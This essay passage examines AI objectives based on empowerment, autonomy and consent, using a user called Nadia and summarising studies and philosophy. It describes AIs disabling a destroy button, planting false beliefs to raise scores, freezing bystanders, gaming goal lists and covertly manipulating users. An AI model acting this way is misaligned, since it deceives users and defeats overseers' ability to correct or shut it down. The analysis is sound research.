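In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of people also followed the chatbot's advice when the stakes were high. Following it may have been sensible, since the advice was nearly always safe, but the result suggests that a right to ignore the chatbot wouldn't by itself do much to limit its influence. Nadia's friends could notice a change that she doesn't, if she still asks them for advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people.

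People can sometimes consent to having their standards changed. They do it whenever they start therapy, join a religion or have a child, even though they can't know beforehand how they will see things afterwards. They usually have some idea of which parts of themselves might change. The company could ask users of a wellbeing mode which parts of themselves they want help changing and which the model should leave alone. Nadia might say that she wants help with her fear of failure but that her ambition is off limits unless she raises it. The company could keep her original answer and show it to her later, so that she at least notices how her views have changed. But holding her to that answer permanently would bring back the lock-in of the initial-reward objective.

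The mode could also end after a few weeks. In Mexico, the benefits continued after people stopped using the app, so a short programme may be enough, and it would leave less time for gradual influence. The obstacle is commercial, because a company that relies on subscriptions earns little from people who get better and leave.

Some of the protection has to come from looking at many users together. Nobody can tell from Nadia's transcript whether she outgrew her ambition or the chatbot wore it down. But a company could randomly assign users to different versions of the mode and count how many give up a goal they named at the start. If twice as many users decided to remain receptionists under one version as under another, and no more became nurses, an auditor would have grounds to investigate that version, even if all of those users were happy with the result.

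## An AI that maximises people's power to choose

Nadia rates her own life on the questionnaire, and the chatbot can change how she rates it. Designers could instead measure what she is able to do, such as whether she could become a nurse if she tried, stay a receptionist if she preferred, or move to another city. This is close to Sen's proposal for judging wellbeing. An AI rewarded for widening Nadia's options doesn't need information about her preferences, so it seems to have no incentive to change them.

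### Empowerment in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. It treats a person's actions as messages sent into the world, and counts how much of the message survives in what happens next:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\ I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here s is the present situation, A is the person's action and S′ is the later state of the world. I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that seeing S′ reveals about A. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, p(a), so empowerment is a *channel capacity*, the most information that a channel, such as a phone line, can carry.

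Suppose Nadia has eight buttons, each of which opens a different door. If she presses one at random, an observer has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about which one she pressed. Seeing the open door removes all of it, so the mutual information between button and door is 3 bits. No other way of choosing buttons gives more, because eight outcomes can't carry more than 3 bits, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If the buttons worked in pairs, and each button opened one of its pair's two doors at random, the observer could only tell which pair she had used, and her empowerment would be 2 bits. If the doors opened at random whatever she pressed, her empowerment would be 0.

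The calculation ignores which door Nadia wants. An AI that changed her favourite door would still score 3 bits, so it has no instrumental control incentive on her preferences, but it has no reason to protect them either. If a cult convinced her that only the fifth door leads to salvation, she would press the fifth button for the rest of her life and still score 3 bits, because the maximum includes ways of pressing the buttons that she would never use. Sharma and colleagues, who looked for value judgments that weren't people's own, would probably call her disempowered. She would also score 3 bits if someone had swapped all the labels and she never got the door she wanted.

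The maximum is hard to compute in larger worlds, so researchers often use *effective empowerment*, which is calculated from how the person actually acts. This makes the score depend on the person's preferences again. If Nadia always presses the fifth button, her choice carries no information and her effective empowerment is 0 bits. An AI could therefore raise her score by making her undecided. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to text. Under some assumptions, its method trains an assistant to suggest text that would have low empowerment if the person wrote it, which in practice means text that a language model can easily predict.

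### Nine useless bits

Empowerment also counts outcomes nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that decides which of two control panels will respond to a person over three steps.

One panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. At each step they can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits. The other panel lets them reach any one of four goals at any of the three steps, or no goal at all, which gives 13 distinguishable sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore turns on the useless switches and makes every goal unattainable. With more switches and more steps, the difference between the scores grows without limit. Real environments are full of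 such switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that we care whether a room is clean, not about the position of each dust particle.

People also want to use their options, even if that leaves them with fewer. An autopilot that maximised a pilot's empowerment might hover instead of landing, because an aircraft in the air can go to more places than one on the ground.

### Power to reach many possible goals

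Heitzig and Potham (2026) reintroduce goals in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which builds on their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). The AI, which they call a robot, has a list of goals that people might have, each defined as a set of states of the world, and a model of how each person would behave if they were pursuing each goal. It never guesses which goal a person actually has.

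For a person h and a goal g, the *capability* C is 1 if the world is already in a state that satisfies g, and 0 if the run has ended without reaching one. Otherwise

$$C_h^g(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big]$$

where γ_h is slightly less than 1. So C is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Their individual power adds up these capabilities:

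$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Again, someone who can choose among eight goals and is sure to reach the chosen one has 3 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2. With that value, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success add 4 × (½)² = 1 to the sum, as much as one goal that is certain to succeed.

The next formula combines the power of different people:

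$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have 1 bit, a single yes-or-no choice. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the AI takes away one person's choice and gives the other a million options, the sum rises slightly above 1 and P falls slightly below 0. P would fall however many options the second person gained.

The long-term objective treats time and chance in a similar way:

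$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

When η and ρ are positive, periods and possible futures in which people have little power count heavily. The AI picks actions with a higher L more often, but it doesn't always pick the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully could drive those aspects to extremes.

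### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the AI's behaviour in several small models. In one, it decides how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. The person picks the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β is how reliably they act on their goal. Their power is highest at

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ = 2, someone with β = 2 should get about 6 options and someone with β = 3 about 19. An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as it could.

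The AI also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Their capability for the order they meant to give is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once and 0.964 if it asks them to confirm. With two confirmations it drops to 0.958, because every question takes time and gives them another chance to make a mistake. The AI eventually obeys, since a goal it never helped with would count as out of reach. But in this model it has committed in advance to obeying a confirmed order. Without that commitment, it might reconsider an order that would greatly reduce the person's later power.

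Such an AI would usually let people pause it but not destroy it. In a numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves its pause button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. It disables the button that would destroy it unless it expects the person to hardly ever press that button. This is worrying because the people most likely to press either button are those who have decided they would be better off without the AI.

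These results are proofs and calculations about toy models. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise that the AI would also show other behaviours, such as following social norms. Their 2025 paper also includes an experiment in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The AI was rewarded only for the person's power to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

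### Raising the score by changing the person

The AI gains nothing by changing which goal a person has, because the formula adds up all the goals on the list. But each capability depends on how the person would behave, which depends on their beliefs, habits and clarity of mind. The AI can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on all three.

The table compares four things an AI might do to Nadia, assuming its model of her includes what she believes about her own chances.

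| What the AI does | Her empowerment as channel capacity | Her power in Heitzig and Potham's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches her the biology she needs for the nursing course | Rises | Rises |
| Falsely convinces her that she would fail the course | Unchanged | Falls, because she would be less likely to apply even if nursing were her goal |
| Falsely convinces her that she is bound to pass | Unchanged | Rises, if confidence makes her more likely to apply |
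| Talks her out of wanting to be a nurse | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The second row shows an improvement on channel capacity, which doesn't account for discouragement. The third row shows the drawback of this improvement, since a formula that responds to useful beliefs also rewards useful falsehoods.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a version of this problem. They expect their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave everyone with less power. For example, suppose each fisher on a lake keeps to a quota only if they expect the others to. If they know that most of the others cheat, they all cheat, the fish run out and everyone's options shrink. The AI could raise its score by falsely telling each fisher that the others were keeping to the quota. Heitzig and Potham write that such effects occur only when they increase people's total power, so it is unclear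 whether they are undesirable.

As a remedy, they suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI's model predicts. This would also encourage the AI to share what it knows. But if the fishers believe the lie, they keep to the quota, which makes the belief true and closes the gap. The penalty therefore works best against false beliefs that stay false. It also covers only beliefs about people's behaviour, and not, for example, beliefs about how hard a nursing course is.

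The AI can also score higher by raising β, which measures how closely someone's actions follow a given goal. With β = 2, a person with eight options gets the one they want 51% of the time and has about 1.1 bits of power. With β = 3, they get it 74% of the time and have about 2.1 bits. An AI could thus almost double their power without adding any options. Heitzig and Potham state this incentive openly and seem to approve of it. Much of the resulting influence would be welcome, such as giving clearer instructions or helping the person sleep well. But β doesn't distinguish someone who hesitates because they doubt the goal from someone who keeps pressing the wrong button, so a pep talk that removed the doubts would count as empowerment.

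Habits raise a similar issue. The 2025 model treats behaviour as a mix of deliberate choice and habit, and habit partly reflects social norms. Someone who visits an elderly neighbour every Sunday, whatever their current goal, has less time for most of the goals on the list. Unless the visits serve enough other goals, the AI scores higher on its objective if the habit weakens.

The list of goals is another weak point, because an AI could raise everyone's score by splitting the goals it finds easy to serve into many small variations. Heitzig and Potham note this risk and consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But every position of the useless switches would then count as a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, also warn that an AI can game the choice of goals, and they consider none of the measures they study safe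 as an objective by itself. They suggest using logs of real interactions to compare how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. They want this comparison used only for monitoring and kept out of training.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what a person wants and gives those goals more weight. This would make the AI more useful, since Nadia would get more help with nursing than with goals she has never considered. But it would also undo the main advantage of the approach, because once the weights follow her goals, the AI would get a higher score by persuading her to want something easier.

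### People who get in the way

An AI that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in grids of 25 squares containing walls, boxes, an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square and get a new one when they arrive. The assistant can help or hinder them by moving boxes.

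The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. An assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment over a run than they would with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 randomly generated layouts per row.

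| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants parked on the bystander's goal square or in a narrow gap, while others left a bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit. Those that could freeze the bystander often did so when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it allows for those movements and gives the assistant less reason to stop them.

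When the assistant was powerful, training it on empowerment was clearly safer for the bystander than training it on the user's goal. However, the percentages depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that acts at random. A random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander trapped counts as harmful, even though it would count as having no effect if the baseline were no assistant. The percentages also don't show how much power the bystanders lost, and these simulated bystanders never learned to avoid the assistant.

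Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula for P is more protective than a sum because it gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. But it requires a model of everyone the AI might affect, and a personal assistant will rarely know much about the strangers its user passes.

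### Losing options by ceasing to value them

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI needs an explicit objective to protect people's agency, because doing what people intend isn't enough. By agency they mean having valuable goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. Their argument starts from the claim that people's intentions are partly a product of their surroundings, which will increasingly include AI, and it doesn't assume that the AI lies or seeks power. People are also poor at noticing when they have lost control, because they can still feel in control. An AI judged by whether people approve of its actions can succeed by solving their problems or by making their wishes simpler and more predictable. Mitelut and colleagues expect the second to be easier, so they think an AI will tend towards it unless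 its objective counts the loss of agency separately.

They illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. At each step, random outside influences slightly change how much the person values each option. Over 10,000 steps without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks the person values most, and each recommendation makes that option slightly more attractive. Although this effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, the person ends up choosing a single option.

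Such a small nudge can matter because repeated nudges in the same direction add up, while random influences largely cancel out. If each random influence moved an option's value up or down by one unit, 10,000 of them would typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. The same number of nudges of 1/200 of a unit, all in one direction, would move it 50 units. The AI then recommends the favoured option even more consistently.

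The simulation supports only part of the argument. It shows that honest recommendations can narrow what someone wants if each one also makes the recommended option more attractive. But the researchers built in that increase in attractiveness, and the AI never discovers that simpler wishes are easier to satisfy. The narrowing is a side effect, so the simulation isn't evidence that an AI would learn to cause it on purpose. When the researchers put a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of an option, the person's choices stayed more varied. They call this result trivial because the limit rules out the shifts that caused the narrowing.

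Maximising empowerment wouldn't have helped. All four options remain available to the person throughout, so their empowerment stays at log₂ 4 = 2 bits. They have lost interest in three of the options, but channel capacity doesn't measure interest.

### Which choices count?

Mitelut and colleagues define agency so that it can register such a loss:

$$F_t=\sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

Here each g is a goal available to the person at time t, and f scores both how much the goal would contribute to their long-term wellbeing and how able they are to achieve it. A further term penalises any action that lowers the score of an existing goal, so that large gains elsewhere don't easily offset the loss. For simplicity, the measure includes only goals that promote wellbeing. Somebody therefore has to judge which goals do, and a measure of power was supposed to avoid that judgment.

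Any version probably has to rely on a judgement about which choices matter. Eight brands of toothpaste give a shopper 3 bits of choice, while deciding whether to have a child is worth 1 bit. Anyone who finds this ranking absurd thinks that some choices matter more than others, and bits don't measure how much a choice matters. Even the toothpaste figure depends on a decision to count the brands as different outcomes. For channel capacity, that decision is part of how the designers describe the states of the world, and in Heitzig and Potham's formula it is part of the list of goals.

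Heitzig and Potham would derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data on any individual. This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection, because a designer can list nursing as something people might want without knowing whether Nadia wants it, and the public can inspect and debate the list. A broad list is also less likely than a questionnaire to encourage an AI to lower her ambitions. But the formula treats every goal on the list equally, so someone still has to decide how finely to divide the goals. If the list had one entry for nursing and thirty for different kinds of office work, an AI could raise Nadia's score more by helping her move to another office job than by helping her qualify as a nurse.

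*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* raises the further difficulty that a person's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation. If a chatbot talks Nadia out of nursing but nursing stays on her list of options, her power score will be the same as if she had changed her mind by herself.

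## A person made autonomous by someone else

Whether Nadia changed her own mind about nursing or a chatbot changed it for her is a question about *autonomy*, or governing oneself. Roughly, people are autonomous when they have the ability and opportunity to act on their own values and reasons, and do so. Empowerment measures only the opportunity. Designers who also care where Nadia's values come from could try to measure her autonomy and reward an AI for increasing it. The AI would then be causing her to govern herself, which sounds like a contradiction.

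### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When persuasion fails, the dean hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

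In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr (2019) retells the story with Beth as a student. To her surprise, she finds that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays at home, and the decision feels ordinary to her.

Suppose designers reward an AI for a measure of autonomy, M, that depends only on a person's present psychology, θ. Ann and Beth match in every respect that the measure covers, so

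$$M(\theta_{\text{Ann}})=M(\theta_{\text{Beth}})$$

and the AI has no reason to prefer helping someone become an Ann to producing a Beth. A more thorough questionnaire wouldn't help. Only Beth's memories give her away, and the brainwashers could have changed those too.

In practice, such an AI might well choose to produce a Beth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its reward is the sum of a person's yearly autonomy scores over ten years. Ordinary development raises the score by a point a year, from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. Brainwashing that raises the score to 10 in the first year and keeps it there earns 100.

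### Desires that fit together

Some philosophers accept that Beth is as autonomous as Ann. On *structural* accounts, autonomy depends on how a person's attitudes fit together now. Harry Frankfurt's version is based on people's desires about their own desires. He compares two addicts who can't resist a drug. One wishes the craving didn't move him, so it acts on him like an outside force, while the other is glad to have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a strict account of this kind implies that an addict who doesn't object to the addiction is autonomous.

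Beth's case is the main objection to structural accounts, because they count her as autonomous when she wholeheartedly endorses desires that someone else put there. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025) quotes him as writing that if someone is fully behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". That passage is about moral responsibility, but *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) quotes another in which he makes the same claim about autonomy.

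Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar view of blame. He uses another of Mele's examples, in which brainwashers turn a woman into a psychological copy of the cult leader Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, the injured person has good reason to resent her, because the malice is real wherever it came from. This is plausible for blame but less so for autonomy. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that our unease about such cases is about the manipulated person's lost autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require. So one can blame Beth for letting down her camping friends and still think that someone else took control of her life.

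In *Manipulated Agents*, a review of a later book by Mele, Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could have denied that manipulated people really identify with their new desires. Gerald Dworkin's structural account in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) includes a similar condition. He describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them, provided that manipulation or hypnosis hasn't subverted that reflection. Beth fails this condition, but nobody can check that from her present attitudes alone, so a designer who adopts it needs to know about her past.

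A purely structural measure also has the same weakness as the Satisfaction with Life Scale when used as an objective, because an AI can make people's desires match what they want to desire by changing either one. Quitting a drug takes a long time and often fails, so the AI would probably learn to make the unwilling addict stop minding the addiction.

### Where the values came from

*Historical* accounts add a condition about how people came to have their values. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) compares several. In John Christman's 1991 version, a desire is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and if this approval didn't result from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. The old Beth would have been horrified by the dean's plan, so her new love of work fails the test.

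In Mele's own version, roughly, people don't hold a value autonomously if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities to assess and revise their values and left them practically unable to shed it. Being unable to shed a value doesn't by itself make it non-autonomous. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, points out that most people can't drop their important values at will, and gives his concern for his wife's welfare as an example. Ann probably couldn't stop loving philosophy either, but nobody bypassed her judgment to make her love it.

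Christman later replaced the 1991 test with a hypothetical one. A desire is autonomous only if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on it at length with an accurate account of how it arose. Weimer objects that the result depends on the person's present psychology. If the brainwashers had also made Beth admire efficient shortcuts, she could read the dean's whole file and feel grateful rather than alienated.

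A good history isn't enough for autonomy either. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. The craving still passes Christman's original test because she chose to develop it. Weimer concludes that people must also keep control over the values they have. Without that requirement, someone could count as autonomous even if an AI helped them form a value fairly and then kept them from giving it up.

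The hardest case for historical accounts is probably one in which nobody interferes with the person. In another of Mele's examples, a goddess who can predict the whole future creates an embryo that will grow into a man called Ernie, knowing that thirty years later he will do something she wants. Ernie grows up and makes decisions like anyone else. De Marco and Cyr explain that nobody bypasses his capacities, because the goddess acts before he has any.

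| Is this person autonomous? | Ann | Beth | Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christman in 1991 | Yes | No | Probably |
| Christman later | Yes | Yes, if the brainwashers also made her approve of their methods | Depends on how he would take the news about the goddess |
| Mele's bypassing condition | Yes | No | Nothing rules it out |

One could reply that Ernie is autonomous, since his life differs from other lives only in that someone foresaw and intended part of it. This reply means accepting a condition for autonomy that people can meet even when someone who predicts them well enough controls a great deal of their lives.

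Ordinary changes in values raise a different difficulty. Cyr quotes Nomy Arpaly's remark that some people's values change in ways "just as uninvited" as Beth's. Religious converts and new parents sometimes report such changes, and a condition strict enough to exclude Beth may exclude them too. De Marco and Cyr describe a gentle woman whom a freak electrical storm turns into a killer overnight. Many people would hesitate to hold her responsible even though nobody manipulated her, so the absence of a manipulator may not be enough to distinguish the convert from Beth.

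### Adding the past to the objective

An AI's designers could reward M(θ, h), a measure that depends on both the person's psychology, θ, and the history of their values, h. Beth would then score lower than Ann, so crude brainwashing would no longer earn the AI a high reward. The AI's best strategy would instead depend on how the designers learn about h.

If the designers rely on what people remember, the AI can influence the memories. Mele has a thought experiment about "minutelings", cloned bodies that receive a copy of someone's mind, including false memories. A minuteling would sincerely describe a childhood it never had. A chatbot can't do anything so drastic, but it could keep asking Nadia when she first began to doubt that nursing was for her, until she remembered her decision as one she had been approaching for years. If the designers ask whether she endorses the way she changed, the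 chatbot can influence her endorsement too, as the brainwashers could under Christman's later test.

Even a perfect record of what happened would leave a problem, because the AI helps shape the history being recorded. If the measure gives credit for weighing alternatives, the AI can offer Nadia three careers, two of which it expects her to reject. She really does weigh them, and nobody bypasses her judgment. The better the AI predicts her choices, the closer it comes to the goddess's position.

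A person's history may work better as a limit on the AI's conduct than as part of its reward. Mele distinguishes positive historical conditions, which require a certain kind of past, from negative ones, which require only the absence of something such as brainwashing. He prefers negative conditions because of Athena, an imaginary woman who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values and the power to drop any of them at once. If she is possible, she might be autonomous without any past. Designers have a more practical reason to prefer negative conditions. Rewarding an AI for meeting a positive condition gives it a reason to stage the required history, and banning certain methods avoids this. A developer can also log everything a chatbot tells its users and so rely less on their memories.

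Someone still has to define the banned methods. The condition Mele defends in most detail covers recent manipulation without consent that suddenly and radically changes values the person was responsible for having. He presents this as one way to lose responsibility, without claiming it is the only one. As a rule for an AI, it would forbid what the dean did but allow a chatbot to gently discourage Nadia for three months.

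### Causing, overruling and letting go

People who call it paradoxical to make someone autonomous may have different situations in mind. One is a parent causing a child to become self-governing. Another is a friend overruling your choice tonight so that you have more choices next year. A third is a teacher trying to make a pupil independent while the pupil does whatever the teacher suggests.

Philosophers of education have long discussed the parent's situation. Kant asked in his lectures on education how one can cultivate freedom under constraint. Every autonomous adult was once a baby who had no say in their upbringing, so if outside causes ruled out autonomy, nobody would have any. Some philosophers hold that people can't govern themselves if events beyond their control determine their motives, but that view gives us no way to distinguish the dean from a good school.

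The contradiction disappears if we separate an ability from its use. A teacher who shows children how to check a claim gives them that ability, but their conclusions can still depend on the evidence, and they can check the teacher's claims too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with indoctrination that removes a person's ability to question their own attitudes, which in effect leaves the indoctrinators in charge. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg adds that children have leanings of their own from early on. Parents who respond to these leanings let children help shape the adults they become.

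Making someone self-governing is therefore harmless when it builds abilities that the person can use against whoever taught them and doesn't overwrite values the person has already formed. Beth's case shows why the abilities alone aren't enough. Weimer notes that brainwashers can leave their victim's capacity for reflection intact and make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them and seldom questions them.

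In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the conditioning starts in childhood, so there are no earlier values to overwrite. The citizens can do whatever they want, but their community has taught them to want only what they can have, which is a planned form of adaptive preference. McKenna quotes Robert Kane's objection that the conditioners, not the citizens, created the citizens' purposes. Such conditioning differs from good teaching because it settles what people will want instead of helping them decide. An AI's designers would have trouble measuring that difference. For example, if they rewarded an AI tutor whenever pupils disagreed with it, the tutor might teach them to disagree out of habit.

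The friend who overrules you faces a conflict between your choices at different times. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society shouldn't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the contract would end the freedom that justifies letting him choose. An AI that maximised autonomy over a lifetime would extend this reasoning much too far. Having a child, joining a monastery and promising to care for a parent all reduce a person's later choices. If overruling Nadia reduces her autonomy by one point today, and caring for her mother would reduce it by five over the next ten years, the AI overrules her. Chappell's *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* suggests a more permissive way to value autonomy, including letting people put a weak present preference above a strong future one.

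The teacher's difficulty is more practical. A pupil who hears "think for yourself" may obey and then wait to be told whether she did it correctly. Teachers can handle this by withdrawing their help in stages and accepting worse work for a while. Dependence at the start does no harm if it shrinks. But a company that measures autonomy only among current users stops counting people once they can manage alone and leave. Its AI may then score best by keeping users almost independent for years.

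### Promoting autonomy or respecting it

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting autonomy means bringing about as much of it as possible. Honouring or respecting it means treating each person as having authority over their own life, even when violating that authority would produce more autonomy overall. Suppose the dean could brainwash Beth into founding a school that would make a hundred children more autonomous. Someone who only promotes autonomy has a reason to brainwash her, but someone who respects Beth's autonomy will refuse.

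Harry Brighouse draws a related distinction between teaching children the skills to live autonomously if they wish and trying to ensure that they do. A pupil who learns those skills and then chooses a traditional religious life is a success for a school with the first aim, but might lower the score of an AI whose objective rewards independent living.

Chappell argues that people who value autonomy can still accept consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results. A consequentialist can treat people's preferences about their own lives as decisive. On this view, if a young man wants to leave his strict religious community, the wishes of those who want him to stay don't count, however many of them there are, unless his leaving would seriously harm their own lives.

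But consequentialists also add up autonomy across people. In one thought experiment, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Chappell says maximising autonomy favours the push, because five people then get the futures they want instead of one. He accepts that there are strong practical reasons to give people a right not to be used this way, but thinks those reasons come from the right's good effects and not from the value of autonomy itself.

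Chappell is right that one can value autonomy without believing in such rights for their own sake. But his argument takes people's preferences as given, and an AI can change them. Beth's new preferences are about her own life, and her long days at work satisfy them, so undoing what the dean did would not increase the satisfaction of such preferences, which is what the AI would maximise. Consequentialists can still oppose building this AI for the kind of practical reason Chappell gives for rights. Building systems that don't try to maximise autonomy may be the best way to get as much of it in the world as possible.

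### Secret steering for good ends

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a chatbot covertly promoted aims such as autonomy. They randomly assigned 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to six conditions and had them talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness.

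| The chatbot's hidden aim | Tailored to the user's profile | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, such as making the user dependent on AI | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Prosocial, such as promoting the user's autonomy or healthy ways of coping | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
| None: a neutral assistant that gives pros and cons | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |

At each level of tailoring, the harmful and prosocial chatbots had the same instructions except for their aim. Both were told to guide users secretly, present the aim as the best choice and keep users from realising the chatbot had an agenda. At each turn, the software gave the chatbot three persuasion tactics, of which it could use one or none. The tactics came from a list that included guilt, flattery and making people doubt their own perceptions.

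Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of five to ten turns. One statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. The ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. This average includes the neutral conditions and counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show how well the prosocial steering worked. The evidence is clearer for the harmful aims, which roughly doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief. Participants gave the second rating straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

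The ratings also don't show whether anyone became more autonomous, because they concerned beliefs about the topic. But the experiment does show how easily a developer can put a good aim into instructions written for exploitation. A chatbot that follows such instructions doesn't respect a person's autonomy, even if it promotes it. When human annotators rated a small sample of conversations, their manipulation scores separated the prosocial chatbots from the neutral ones almost perfectly, as they did for the harmful chatbots.

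This kind of influence may also be hard to audit. Shen and colleagues tried nine scores based on earlier methods for detecting manipulation and related faults. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably related to how much people's beliefs changed, with a correlation of 0.14. Four language models predicted the change better from the transcripts, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. They did worst on the tailored prosocial chatbot, where the correlations were 0.18 to 0.34.

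### Asking first

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, has informally suggested that designers should have the AI work from informed consent instead of measuring autonomy and optimising it. On Demski's rough definition, a person consents to X if they want X and understand the consequences of the AI doing X. X is something like a probability distribution over the plans the AI might carry out, so the AI could do complicated work without asking about every step. Demski also thinks that respecting people's autonomy includes letting them make bad decisions.

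Requiring informed consent would have stopped the dean, because Beth would have refused before she was changed. It would also rule out using the secret instructions from Shen and colleagues' experiment in a real product, since users can't give informed consent to a plan that requires them not to know about it.

An AI that needs a person's consent before it can pursue its goal has a reason to seek that consent. Suppose it can describe a plan in ten ways, all of them accurate, and predicts that 30% of people would agree after the most sobering description and 80% after the most appealing one. If it always uses the most appealing one, many of the people who agree do so because of how it described the plan.

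Kumar argues in *Consent across power differentials* that this problem remains even if the more powerful party sincerely wants to respect the other's wishes. For example, a babysitter might know from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in any situation the babysitter could set up. The babysitter then can't avoid influencing what the child asks for, so it's unclear how to give the child a meaningful choice. In general, the powerful party can manipulate any indicator of consent, perhaps by accident. An AI could have this kind of power without using force, by being faster or better informed than the user.

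Kumar thinks a single agreement at the start isn't enough, because people also need room to change their minds and to notice and respond to things they couldn't have foreseen. Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as much as possible and make decisions jointly, but doubts that anyone can remove that difference completely.

Consent can still be a useful safeguard if the AI controls less of the process. A company could have people rather than the AI write the description of a plan and test whether readers understand it. It could also give Nadia a week to discuss the plan with friends before she answers. None of this would prove that her answer was free of the AI's influence, but the AI would have fewer ways to produce the answer it needed.

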